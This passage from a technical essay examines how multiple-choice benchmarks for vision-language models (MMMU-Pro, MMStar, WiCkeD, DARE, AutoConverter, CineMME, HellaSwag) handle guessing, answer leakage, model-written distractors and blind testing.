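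The effect of step-by-step reasoning fits the same explanation. On absent-answer items without a hint, it raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score from 4.5% to 37.9% but GPT-4o's only from 45.6% to 47.7%. Self-reflection, in which a model reviews its own answer, raised GPT-4o's score to 55.2%. With self-reflection, GPT-4o correctly declined to answer 75.1% of the altered items, up from 52.3%, but its accuracy on the ordinary ones fell from 80.2% to 69.8%. Part of the improvement therefore came from declining more often, whether or not the right answer was missing.

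### "None of the above" as a regular option

*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) applies a milder version of this idea to text benchmarks. It deletes one option at random from each item and adds "None of the above" at the end. With four options, the deleted one is the key about a quarter of the time, and in those cases "None of the above" becomes the new key. Otherwise the original key remains and the new option is a distractor. The number of options stays the same, and so does the chance level. In the absent-answer test, by contrast, every item appears once with its key and once without.

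The method fails on questions whose correct answer is only the best of several acceptable ones. One example in the paper is a question about the best definition of media convergence. If the program deletes that definition, the second-best one becomes the correct answer, so "None of the above" would be wrong. The researchers trained a classifier to find such questions and left them unchanged. These questions make up about 20% of MMLU and its two variants, and less than 5% of the other three benchmarks.

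Average accuracy across 18 open-weight language models fell from 70.8% to 58.5%, with drops ranging from 7.3 to 19.7 points. Elhady and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra reasoning needed to notice that the right answer is missing, but a tendency to avoid "None of the above" could have a similar effect. On four-option items, a model that never chose that option would lose about a quarter of its correct answers, or nearly 18 points for the average model. Exam research cited in the paper finds that test-takers tend to avoid "None of the above" even when it is correct.

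Written reasoning made little difference overall. On MMLU and its variants, models lost an average of 5.6 points when they answered directly and 5.2 when they reasoned first. But some models lost much less when they reasoned first, including two small models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which lost 2.0 and 2.5 points, and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, which lost 1.4.

### New options, prompts and answer formats

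*DARE* (Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić, 2024) kept the image and question but changed the options. For most question types, annotators wrote up to four correct and four incorrect answers, and the researchers drew three sets of four options from these, each with one correct answer. A model has to get all three sets right, and guessing at random on each set would achieve this for 1 item in 64. Depending on the question type, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 20.8 to 34.2 points lower than on a single set, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.5 to 22.4 points lower.

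The counting questions give the cleanest comparison, because the correct number stays the same and only its wording changes, for example from "3" to "there are 3". Gemini scored 36.4% on them, 20.8 points lower than with one set of options. On questions about location, the correct answer itself can change, because one option may locate a spoon relative to a plate and another relative to a cup. The three sets are then closer to three different questions, so part of the drop comes from added difficulty.

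The same study varied the instructions. Most scores moved by only a few points across three differently worded prompts, but Gemini's accuracy on spatial questions had a standard deviation of 11 points. Changing the answer format had larger effects. When the prompt asked for answers in JSON, a machine-readable format, LLaVA 1.6 fell from 51.2% to 29.6% on commonsense questions and Idefics2 scored 0 in every category, while Gemini rose from 83.8% to 87.9% on questions about culture.

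In another variant, the prompt allowed any number of correct options, including none. When no option was correct, GPT-4 Turbo answered correctly on only 17% to 54% of items, depending on the category, and LLaVA 1.6 on none. Idefics2 scored 100% on these items when it had to answer in JSON, but 0% on all others. The scorer probably treated its unusable replies as empty lists, which are the correct answer when no option is correct. A test that rewards selecting no option also needs ordinary items, as in dual accuracy, to detect high scores that come from unusable replies.

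### Do these tests still trouble recent models?

Reordering seems to matter much less now, at least on average. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on six video benchmarks with the options shuffled. No score changed by more than 1.3 points. Replacing the option letters with digits changed its scores by at most 0.6 points and an agent system's by at most 1.1.

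This was one random shuffle, though, and an average can stay the same while individual answers change. On EgoSchema, accuracy went from 80.6% to 80.2%, a net loss of two questions out of 500. But the 95% interval for the change (−3.0 to +2.2 points) is about as wide as expected if 9% of the answers had switched between right and wrong. Some answers would switch even if the researchers reran the test unchanged, but requiring a correct answer in both orders would still have lowered the score by four or five points. Piercy and colleagues do not claim that order is irrelevant, since only half of their intervals for shuffling and relabelling stayed within the two-point margin they had set in advance.

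Answer format can still distort a recent model's score, though in the following example the scoring program is mainly at fault. In a blind test on QBench-Video, the benchmark's own scorer gave Gemini 3.6 Flash 17.3% because it rejected letters in brackets. A less strict scorer gave the same answers 50.8%.

The tests with no correct option revealed larger weaknesses in the best models they covered, but those models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, are now old. The results don't show how often a model from 2026 would choose a wrong option when the right one is missing. Reasoning models' scores fell only slightly on WiCkeD, which suggests that newer models may do better. However, those were text questions, so noticing a missing answer did not depend on reading a picture correctly.

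## MMMU and MMMU-Pro: filtering, ten options and questions printed in the image

Rotating the options or deleting the key doesn't fix questions that a model can answer without the picture, so test designers have to find and remove them. Two teams did this in 2024 for MMMU, a benchmark of about 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks. MMMU covers 30 subjects, from art theory to mechanical engineering, and its images include charts, maps, diagrams and chemical structures. Most questions have four options. Developers were soon quoting an MMMU score with each new model.

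### MMMU without its images

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* tested 22 language models on the text of MMMU and five other benchmarks, without the images. Gemini Pro scored 42.9% on MMMU's validation set, where guessing scores 22.1% and always choosing the most frequent answer scores 26.8%. For more than 20% of the questions, at least six of the eight strongest language models chose the right answer. If eight models guessed independently on four-option questions, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

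Providing the images improved scores surprisingly little. Gemini Pro Vision scored 44.4% with them, only 1.5 points more than its text-only counterpart. Qwen1.5-72B, another text model, scored 42.4% when the prompt included two worked examples, beating 10 of the 16 vision-language models that were given the images. Without the examples it scored 21.4%, about the same as guessing. The examples mainly stop a model from refusing to answer or replying in an unusable format, so a text-only score without them can badly understate how many questions can be answered from the text alone.

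The paper introduced two measures to separate what a model gets from the images from what it may have memorized:

multi-modal gain = score with images − blind score

multi-modal leakage = blind score − score of the underlying language model, or 0 if that is negative

The table shows both for four models on MMMU, with all scores in percent.

| Model | With images | Blind | Its language model | Gain | Leakage |
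|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 53.6 | 45.1 | 41.2 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| InternVL-Chat-v1.2 | 49.1 | 41.7 | 37.6 | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 44.4 | 39.4 | 42.9 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Sphinx-X-MoE | 44.8 | 43.6 | 25.7 | 1.2 | 17.9 |

Sphinx-X-MoE stands out because it did almost as well without the images as with them, and its blind score was 17.9 points above that of Mixtral-8x7B, the language model it was built on. The paper suspects leaked test questions, as it did for Yi-VL-34B on ScienceQA, but worked examples again explain part of the gap. With two of them in the prompt, Mixtral scored 35.1%, which would reduce the estimated leakage to 8.5 points. The measure also misses any question the language model itself had memorized, because memorization raises both scores.

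Averaged over 16 models, the gain from images on MMMU was 5.8 points, the lowest of the seven benchmarks compared. The highest was 50.1 on MMBench. The paper attributes the difference to the models' training data overlapping more with MMBench than with MMMU. Simpler explanations are that the picture adds little to many MMMU questions, and that the models of the time probably couldn't do much with a college-level diagram. MMBench's rotation rule also inflates its gain by removing nearly all the lucky guesses from the blind score.

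### The filter behind MMStar

The same team built a new benchmark, MMStar, from the six benchmarks it had tested. Eight language models answered all 22,401 questions from the text alone. The six open models among them got two worked examples in the prompt. The team dropped every question that more than two models answered correctly, which left 11,607. This will have removed some sound questions along with the faulty ones, because models sometimes guess correctly.

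Three experts then reviewed the surviving items by hand and picked 1,500 that depended on the image, 250 for each of six abilities such as fine-grained perception and mathematics. They also considered difficulty, which the team had rated by running 16 vision-language models on the surviving items. The four difficulty levels ranged from "easy" (12 or more models correct) to "tough" (three or fewer). A model's MMStar score therefore depends partly on the mix of levels the experts chose, so the gap between a lower MMStar score and a higher MMMU score doesn't measure how much the model loses without shortcuts.

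On the finished benchmark, the 22 language models scored between 7.2% and 26.4%, where chance was 24.6%. The paper takes this as proof that the questions need their images. The scores of eight models are weak evidence for this, because the filter had removed the questions they tended to get right. The other 14 models' scores are better evidence, and none was much above chance.

GPT-4V's results are another good sign. Its score rose from 46.1% to 57.1% when the team gave it sharper images, which can only help on questions where the model uses the image. Its blind score was 13.5% in both comparisons. That is 11 points below chance, probably because GPT-4V often declined to answer without a picture. The gain measure can mislead in such cases, since a model that refuses to guess will appear to gain more from the images than one that guesses.

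### How MMMU-Pro was built

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng et al., 2024) revises MMMU itself. It gives two examples of questions that Llama-3-70B, a text-only model, answered correctly. One comes with a political cartoon and asks which group gave its strongest support to the Grange, represented by the standing figure. The options are Western farmers, urban immigrants, wealthy industrialists and middle-class managers. Llama chose the farmers, based on the fact that the Grange was a nineteenth-century farmers' organization. The question names the organization, so it can be answered without the cartoon.

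The other example asks for the five stages of infection by a bacteriophage (a virus that attacks bacteria), labelled A to E in a figure. Llama replied that it could not see the image but that the standard order was attachment, penetration, biosynthesis, maturation and lysis. It was right because the letters in the figure follow the biological order, and scrambling them would have fixed this. The options also give away the answer, because each distractor is the correct sequence with two stages swapped. Anyone who takes the most common stage at each position across the four options gets the key without knowing any biology.

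To find such items, the researchers had four open text models (Llama-3-70B, Qwen2-72B, Yi-1.5-34B and Mixtral-8x22B) answer every question ten times. The models had to give an answer even if they responded that they needed the image. A question counted as answerable for a model if the model got it right more than five times out of ten, and the researchers excluded questions that were answerable for at least three of the four models.

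Ten attempts filter out most lucky guesses, but not wrong reasoning that reaches the correct answer every time. A question stays in even if two of the models get it right on all ten attempts, so Llama's success alone would not have removed either of the examples above.

The researchers drew 1,800 of the remaining questions at random, 60 per subject, and raised the number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o wrote the new distractors, and Claude 3.5 removed those that were irrelevant or illogical. A human reviewer then corrected or replaced any that were ambiguous, and two more experts checked the result. The reviewers also threw out 70 questions that had no clear connection to their image, which left 1,730.

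Finally, annotators displayed each question with its picture and options on a simulated screen and took a photograph or screenshot. They varied the backgrounds, fonts and text sizes. In this version the model gets no typed question and has to read everything from the image. The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the scores on this version and the typed ten-option version.

### Where GPT-4o's 19 points went

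GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 69.1% on MMMU's validation set and 49.7% on the photographed questions. The table shows each step of that drop and includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o's closest rival. Scores are percentages, and those in the columns marked "corrected" are chance-corrected.

| Version | Chance level | GPT-4o | Corrected | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
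| MMMU validation set | 22.1 | 69.1 | 0.60 | 68.3 | 0.59 |
| Filtered, four options | 24.9 | 64.7 | 0.53 | 63.7 | 0.52 |
| Filtered, ten options | 12.8 | 54.0 | 0.47 | 55.0 | 0.48 |
| Photographed, ten options | 12.4 | 49.7 | 0.43 | 48.0 | 0.41 |

GPT-4o's raw score fell by 10.7 points when options were added, 4.4 when the questions were filtered, and 4.3 when the questions were printed in the image. After correction for chance, the three drops are much closer in size, and the one from filtering is slightly the largest.

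The filter's share is the hardest to interpret, because the first two rows of the table use different questions. Only 577 of the 1,730 items in MMMU-Pro come from the validation set, and the rest come from other parts of MMMU. So some of the 4.4 points may reflect harder questions or a different balance of subjects. Removing easy questions also lowers the score of a model that was already using the images. To isolate the filter's effect, the researchers would have had to score GPT-4o on the validation set before and after filtering, and on the questions they removed.

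The prompt affected scores about as much as the redesign did. Yue and colleagues tried asking for the letter directly and asking for step-by-step reasoning, and reported the higher score. On the typed ten-option questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.7% when it answered directly and 55.0% when it reasoned first. The 12.3-point difference is larger than the 8.7 points the model lost because of the extra options.

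### How much of the drop is lost guesses?

Yue and colleagues write that the larger number of options makes guessing less effective for models, "forcing them to engage more deeply with the multimodal content". The first claim is simple arithmetic, but the second needs evidence that accuracy drops by more than less effective guessing would explain. Testing it therefore requires working out how large a drop to expect from guessing alone.

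As with MMBench's rotations, suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. With four options GPT-4o scored 64.7%, and chance was 24.9%, so

k = (64.7 − 24.9) / (100 − 24.9) = 0.53

With ten options the model still knows those 53%, but on the other 47% it now guesses right only 12.8% of the time:

expected score = 53.0 + 0.47 × 12.8 = 59.0

GPT-4o actually scored 54.0%. Fewer lucky guesses account for 5.7 points of the 10.7-point drop, but not the other 5.0. The same calculation for other models gives the following results, in percent and points.

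| Model | Four options | Ten options | Ten, if only guessing were lost | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7 | 55.0 | 57.9 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 59.3 | 49.2 | 52.7 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (August 2024) | 60.6 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 64.7 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 52.3 | 38.0 | 44.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.3 | 39.9 | 48.1 | 8.2 |

Lost shortcuts could account for part of the last column. If the key stood out among three distractors, the six new ones may have made it harder to spot. But a model with partial knowledge would show the same pattern. Suppose a model can rule out two thirds of the wrong options on a hard question. With four options, it has two left to choose from and is right half the time. With ten, it has four left and is right a quarter of the time. It loses 25 points on such questions, while a pure guesser loses only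 about 15, and neither has used a shortcut. Yue and colleagues examined questions that models got right with four options and wrong with ten, and found that the models often settled for the closest answer and confused conceptually similar options. Those errors fit partial knowledge at least as well as they fit shortcuts.

The distractors are another possible cause. Some may be defensible answers that the reviewers missed. Because GPT-4o wrote them, they may also be especially likely to mislead GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini, from the same company, had the largest drop in the table, and Claude, which had screened the options, had the smallest. I wouldn't put much weight on this pattern, because Gemini neither wrote nor screened the options and dropped about as much as GPT-4o.

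A more direct test is to run models on the ten-option version without images. Yue and colleagues did this with text-only models and report that filtering and the extra options together cut accuracy significantly. But part of that drop would occur anyway, because a random guess is less likely to be right when there are more options. Asadi and colleagues later found that leading models kept much of their accuracy without images on benchmarks including MMMU-Pro.

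### Reading the question from a photograph

The photographed version contains the same question and options as the typed one, so a model that can read them can still use any shortcut that worked before, such as relying on world knowledge or picking an option that stands out. The 4.3 points that GPT-4o lost at this step are therefore poor evidence of shortcuts. The task got harder in some way, probably because the model had to read the text from an image.

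Yue and colleagues checked this by asking models to copy out the question and options from the photograph. They scored each copy by its edit distance from the original, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other:

text-recognition accuracy = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

Models that copied text accurately still answered many of the photographed questions incorrectly. GPT-4o copied text with 92.3% accuracy and LLaVA-OneVision-72B with 87.8%, but they answered 49.7% and 24.0% of the questions correctly. InternVL2-Llama3-76B copied text about as well as LLaVA-OneVision, at 88.1%, and answered 38.0% correctly. Telling the models to write out the question before solving it made little difference. GPT-4o scored 49.7% with that instruction and 49.4% without it, and the largest improvement in the comparison was 3.2 points.

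Misreading is therefore unlikely to be the main cause for the stronger models, although an average of 92% still allows for an occasional wrong exponent or missing minus sign. For the weaker models, it is clearly part of the problem. LLaVA-NeXT-7B copied the text with 36.6% accuracy and answered 14.6% of the questions correctly, about two points above chance, so its score in this version is almost no evidence of whether it understands diagrams.

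The researchers also examined 60 of GPT-4o's mistakes on the photographed questions and attributed 46% to faulty reasoning, compared with 26% in an earlier analysis of errors on MMMU. Its answers were shorter than on the typed version, with more of the text describing the question and less of it working towards a solution. The researchers' guess is that processing the image leaves the model less able to reason at length. The pattern suggests that the photographs changed how GPT-4o worked, as well as what it could see.

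### The ranking barely moved at the top

With ten typed options, none of the 22 models moved more than two places from its rank on MMMU. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook GPT-4o, but a one-point lead on 1,730 questions is too small to tell them apart. If some models had relied on shortcuts much more than others, removing the shortcuts should have changed the ranking more. Either the models all relied on shortcuts to a similar degree, or most of the drop in scores came from something that affects every model, such as the lower chance of guessing correctly.

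The photographed questions changed the ranking more, mostly among lower-ranked models. LLaVA-OneVision-72B fell from 8th place on MMMU to 13th, and VILA-1.5-40B fell from 12th to 21st. VILA scored 35.9% on the typed ten-option questions but 14.1% on the photographed ones, which is close to guessing. The top five models on MMMU kept their places.

### A human score that nobody measured

The MMMU-Pro results include three levels of human expert performance, at 73.0%, 80.8% and 85.4%. Yue and colleagues estimated these from the answers that 90 experts had given on the original MMMU, using the 577 questions that the two benchmarks share, rather than by having people take the new test.

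The researchers reasoned that an expert who had written out a solution would reach the same answer however many options there were. An expert who hadn't might have been guessing, and would guess correctly less often with ten options. In the middle group, the researchers kept the 462 correct answers, out of 577 answers in total, that came with a written solution. Another 45 answers had no written solution, and 12 of those were correct. The researchers counted only 4 as correct in their estimate, which lowered the total from 474 to 466 and the score from 82.1% to 80.8%. They reused the ten-option figure for the photographed version.

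The estimate assumes that no new distractor would mislead an expert and that no photograph is hard to read, both of which a human test would have checked. If GPT-4o had written a second correct answer for some questions, real experts would have lost points without any change in the estimated scores. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates may be biased. A human test of even a few hundred rewritten items, like the one Chao and colleagues ran on Visual7W, would have helped show how much of the unexplained drop came from faulty distractors.

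### MMMU-Pro at the end of 2026

All of these scores are now out of date. GPT-4o scored about 52% on the official measure in 2024. LLM Reference's *MMMU Pro*, a page that collects published results, lists 84.1% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, 83.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 82.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, all as reported by the developers. These scores are above the middle human estimate, but they don't show that the models beat human experts, because no expert has a measured score. The rise of about 30 points also may not come entirely from better use of images, since the questions have been public for two years and developers may have trained on them unintentionally.

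The newest flagship models are harder to compare on MMMU-Pro because their developers now report other tests. The results tables on the launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* don't include MMMU-Pro. Google DeepMind lists two other visual benchmarks for Gemini 4, Chartography and Blueprint-Bench 2, with best scores of 72.5% and 58.6%.

Independent scores are higher than the developers' own, but the two are not comparable. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* leaderboard, dated September 2026, ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.64%. GPT-5.6 Sol has 88.84%, nearly six points more than OpenAI reported. According to LLM Reference, Vals AI uses the version with four options. With ten options, fewer lucky guesses would lower GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to about 87%, so the rest of the gap must come from other differences, possibly the harder distractors, the photographed questions or the prompt. Because "MMMU-Pro"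 can refer to quite different tests, a score is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

The top eight models on that leaderboard are within 2.4 points of each other, and sampling error alone is about 1.4 points either way. Vals AI now labels the benchmark as archived.

One newer test has no answer options. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) describes 200 private tasks, designed by Google DeepMind, in which a model works from files such as architectural drawings and clinical scans and must produce a report, a spreadsheet or a marked-up image. Artificial Analysis says the tasks require the images. Because there are no answer letters to compare, another AI model checks each piece of work against about 70 criteria written by experts. The best model in November, Claude Fable 5.2, met 57% of the harder criteria, weighted by importance.

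## AutoConverter and CineMME: distractors written by models to defeat models

GPT-4o wrote the extra options in MMMU-Pro, and humans then reviewed the questions. AutoConverter and CineMME rely more on models. In AutoConverter, GPT-4o writes distractors that imitate common mistakes and also checks that they are wrong. In CineMME, a strong model rewrites the distractors of questions that weaker models answer correctly. The main worry about both methods is that models may choose a distractor because it is actually correct.

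### Replacing wrong endings in SWAG and HellaSwag

The method started with text. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, built 113,000 questions from video captions. A typical question describes a woman sitting down at a piano on stage and asks which of four endings comes next. The correct ending is from the video's next caption. For the distractors, a language model wrote 1,023 endings per question, and the researchers chose among them by adversarial filtering:

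1. Divide the questions at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. For each question in the test part, find wrong endings that the classifier scores below the real one, and swap two of them for unused endings with higher scores.
4. Repeat with a new random division until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

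Accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. But the classifier looked only at style, such as length and common words, and these steps could replace a silly ending with a sensible one. When crowd workers ranked the real ending alongside five machine-written ones from the filter, they put a machine-written one first nearly half the time. The researchers kept a real ending as the correct answer only if it ranked first or second, and dropped any machine-written ending ranked above it.

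Within months, the language model BERT scored 86.7% on SWAG. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, found that it still scored 74.8% when it saw only the endings. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) had already pointed to a possible cause. People wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so BERT could learn to tell the two apart. When the filtering was repeated with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because SWAG's language model wrote so poorly. When GPT, a better language model, wrote the wrong endings, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

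Some of that difficulty came from flawed questions. On questions from one set of video captions, filtering lowered BERT's accuracy to 25.5%, about chance, but people scored only 60%. The researchers then replaced endings that crowd workers rated as realistic and kept the questions on which workers agreed most. Human accuracy rose to 94%, and BERT scored 51.7% on the finished test questions from this set. Many of the questions BERT had failed therefore probably had more than one reasonable answer. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), a later audit of HellaSwag, notes that such questions also distort the score expected from guessing.

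The difficulty carried over to models outside the loop. ESIM+ELMo, an older system that had scored 59% on SWAG, scored 33.3% on HellaSwag, while BERT-Large scored 47.3%. But the outside models were all weaker than BERT, so their results don't show how a stronger model would have done.

### How AutoConverter writes a question

In *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) wanted to avoid the problems of grading free text. The official VQAv2 scorer compares wording, so it gives no credit for "Two sinks" when the key is "2". It scored GPT-4o's accuracy at 32%, while human graders put it at 88%. Using a model as the grader worked better, but on another benchmark, two versions of GPT-4o used as graders gave scores that differed by 6%.

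Their system, AutoConverter, takes an image, a question and its correct answer, and adds three distractors. It consists of nine agents, each of which is GPT-4o with a different prompt. Five of them propose distractors, each based on one type of error:

- **Visual errors** come from misreading the picture, for example by following the wrong arrow in a diagram.
- **Reasoning errors** come from a faulty inference, such as reversing cause and effect.
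- **Data errors** come from wrong calculations, units or decimal places.
- **Concept errors** confuse the right idea with a related one.
- **Question bias** produces answers that sound right from the question alone. This proposer doesn't get the image.

A reviewer then suggests how to make each candidate more tempting, or how to change it if it could be correct. The proposers revise their candidates, and a selector picks the three hardest from the whole pool.

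The last two agents check and revise the question. An evaluator rates it from 1 to 5, where 5 means every distractor is clearly wrong. If the rating is below 4, a refiner rewrites the problem distractors and the evaluator rates the question again, for up to three rounds.

In one geometry question, a triangle inside a circle has side AB as the diameter, AC = 8 inches and BC = 15 inches, and the task is to find the radius. The angle at C is a right angle, so AB is √(8² + 15²) = 17 inches and the radius is 8.5 inches. Given the figure, the question and the correct answer, AutoConverter produces the distractors 23, 17 and 9.5.

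Each distractor results from a particular mistake. Adding the two shorter sides gives 23, forgetting to halve the diameter gives 17, and halving 17 incorrectly gives 9.5. If a model makes one of these mistakes, its answer will be among the options. If the distractors were arbitrary numbers, its answer would match none of the options and it could try again. None of the distractors can also be correct, since the radius has only one value.

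### Are AutoConverter's distractors really wrong?

Other subjects are less clear-cut. One MMMU question asks what a painting focuses on, and the correct answer is Manifest Destiny, the nineteenth-century belief that the United States was destined to spread across North America. AutoConverter's distractors include "focus on the sublime in nature", with the explanation that this is visually correct. An art historian might accept that answer too, although one of the original human-written distractors is much the same. The other two new distractors are about untouched landscapes and natural beauty, which makes Manifest Destiny the odd one out, so the question may be both ambiguous and easier to guess.

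Zhang and colleagues ran AutoConverter on 9,450 questions from 20 datasets to measure how often such problems occur. Six PhD students then checked every question the evaluator had rated below 5, plus 1,101 of those rated 5.

| Evaluator's rating | Questions | Valid, according to the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 51% |
| 2 | 162 | 51% |
| 3 | 399 | 63% |
| 4 | 635 | 84% |
| 5 | 8,151 | 95% |

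The researchers removed every question the annotators found faulty, which left 9,018. But nobody checked the other 7,050 questions with the top rating. If 5% of those are faulty as well, about 350 bad questions remain, or 4% of the benchmark. AutoConverter would not have caused most of these, because 59% of the errors the annotators found were wrong answers in the original datasets. The evaluator can't catch such errors, since it is prompted to treat the answer key as correct.

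The researchers also tested how much each agent contributed, using MMMU questions and four small open models. The correctness column is GPT-4o's own average rating, so it is not an independent check.

| Distractors | Correctness (out of 5) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4.59 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4o with one simple prompt | 4.59 | 46.0 |
| AutoConverter without the refiner | 4.28 | 37.8 |
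| AutoConverter without the question-bias proposer | 4.65 | 44.2 |
| Full AutoConverter | 4.69 | 40.7 |

Without the refiner, the questions were almost three points harder but less often valid. As with HellaSwag, some of the extra difficulty probably came from distractors that were arguably correct.

AutoConverter's distractors were about as hard as the human-written ones. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points, but only two of the four models scored lower. PaliGemma-3B dropped from 33.4% to 27.8%, while Qwen2-VL-7B, the strongest of the four, rose from 52.4% to 53.6%. Of the five proposers, the one for question bias made the most difference, even though it is not given the image. Removing the proposer for visual errors raised average accuracy by only 2.1 points.

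### What VMCBench measures

The 9,018 questions form a benchmark called VMCBench. Twelve of its source datasets originally had free-text answers, and the other eight were already multiple-choice but got new distractors. All questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

Zhang and colleagues tested 33 models, whose average scores ranged from 36.4% for Chameleon-7B to 85.0% for Qwen2-VL-72B. Human experts scored 91.7%. Scores varied widely between sources. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 99.1% on questions about scanned documents from DocVQA, but 38.0% on competition mathematics from MathVision.

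The new format seems to preserve the ranking of models. On three of the free-text datasets, rankings based on the converted questions correlated with a model grader's rankings at 0.71 to 0.97, compared with 0.00 to 0.19 for rankings based on matching words.

GPT-4o came second with 80.3% on questions whose distractors it had written. To test whether the choice of writer matters, the researchers also generated questions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.90, so changing the writer doesn't reorder the models much. But the models differ so widely in ability that one model's score could shift by several points without much effect on the correlation. So the test doesn't rule out a modest advantage or disadvantage for the model that wrote the distractors.

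The paper reports no blind tests, and some of its sample questions are easy to answer without the picture. One asks for the proper response to a red traffic light and offers "stop" alongside three longer phrases, such as "speed up to clear the intersection". Another asks who wrote the book in the picture. The correct answer lists professional qualifications after the name, while the distractors are generic names like John D. Smith. SWAG, which also placed a real answer among machine-written ones, had the same problem.

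### CineMME's two rounds of rewriting

AutoConverter bases its distractors on mistakes that GPT-4o predicts other models will make. *CineMME* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) draws on answers that models actually gave. It includes 1,600 multiple-choice questions about short film and television-style clips, covering events, sounds, characters' motives and how scenes are shot.

Commercial models drafted each question and its options. Small open video models, which the paper calls adversaries, then tried to answer. Whenever an adversary answered correctly, a stronger "teacher" model received that adversary's answer and written reasoning, and wrote new distractors to counter the apparent shortcut. The question and the correct answer stayed the same.

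The teacher's prompt suggests several kinds of distractor. One states something true about the clip that doesn't answer the question, much like the image-matching distractors for Visual7W. Others reverse cause and effect, change a word such as "sometimes" to "always", or add a believable invented detail. The prompt also requires every distractor to be definitely wrong, differ in meaning from the correct answer, and match it in length and tone.

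The researchers tracked three models through the process. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Initial questions | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 71.24 | 44.64 | 24.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 68.24 | 46.78 | 20.17 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 57.08 | 35.19 | 11.16 |

The finished questions have six options, so chance is 16.7%. If the questions also had six options during the rewriting, Qwen3-VL ended about eight points above chance and GLM-4.1V more than five points below it.

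Losing every shortcut would lower a model's score only to chance, so a score below chance needs another explanation. The new distractors may have matched GLM-4.1V's particular mistakes, or may have been correct. The way the loop selects questions could also lower the score. Suppose a model guesses on every question and gets a sixth of them right. The teacher rewrites only those, and the model guesses again and gets a sixth of the rewritten ones right. If it repeats its wrong answers on the unchanged questions, its score falls to 1/36, or 2.8%, even though it used neither shortcuts nor understanding in either round.

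Liu and colleagues don't say whether the three models in the table also served as adversaries, so it is unclear how far this applies. If they did, part of the drop is automatic because the distractors were written to defeat them; otherwise, the drop is much better evidence that the new distractors are hard for models in general.

### What the human check changed

After the rewriting, annotators checked that each question had exactly one correct option and that the distractors were plausible. A second person reviewed their work. They discarded ambiguous questions or turned them into open-ended ones. The paper doesn't report how many questions this affected, so the teacher's error rate is unknown.

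Some questions are easy to verify. One asks in which order a character raises three objections to the idea that a planet is Earth, and its six options are the six possible orders, so only one can be right. For another question, the annotators had to judge which interpretation the clip supports better. It asks what a car chase suggests about the professional relationship between the driver and the passenger. One option says the driver is the superior because of his calm signals, while another says the passenger is the leader because he spots the target and orders the pursuit.

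Six volunteers answered 161 of the finished questions and scored 77.64%. They did best on perception (89.19%) and worst on how scenes are presented (66.67%). This gap could arise because questions of interpretation more often have two defensible answers, or because they are harder. Nobody tested people on the initial questions, so we can't tell whether the rewriting also lowered human scores.

Qwen3-VL-30B scored 35.62% on the finished benchmark, almost 11 points more than after the second round. The human check may have removed questions in which a good answer counted as wrong, since BERT's score also rose when people cleaned up HellaSwag. The test settings may also have differed, and a model's score is likely to rise somewhat when researchers retest it on questions chosen because models had failed them.

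### Stronger models and remaining shortcuts

Liu and colleagues ran 20 models on the finished questions. Sixteen, from several developers, scored between 22% and 39%, so the difficulty isn't specific to one model family. The other four did far better, including Gemini 3 Pro at 67.66% and GPT-5 at 63.50%.

These results don't show how much the rewriting affected the strongest models, because the paper doesn't give their scores on the initial questions. Those models may also have had an advantage, because commercial models proposed the original questions and answers, and similar models may tend to agree with those answers.

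High scores also don't show that a model used the whole clip. GPT-5 received still frames without sound, yet it answered 64.08% of the audio questions correctly, only four points less than Gemini 3 Pro, which received the soundtrack. Blind tests on four other models are more direct evidence that shortcuts remain.

| Model | With the clip (%) | Question and options only (%) | Blind retention |
|---|---|---|---|
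| MiMo-v2.5 | 54.94 | 33.19 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 45.25 | 26.88 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 35.62 | 28.00 | 0.60 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 31.50 | 22.19 | 0.37 |

Qwen3-VL, which was given the clips without sound, kept 60% of its margin over chance when it was given no clip at all. Length may be one remaining cue. Options average 23.2 words, while correct answers average 17.5. The second figure includes the 316 open-ended questions, but even if those answers had no words, the correct options would average only 21 words and the distractors almost 24. The teacher apparently failed to match the distractors' length to that of the correct answers, so a model could gain something by preferring shorter options.

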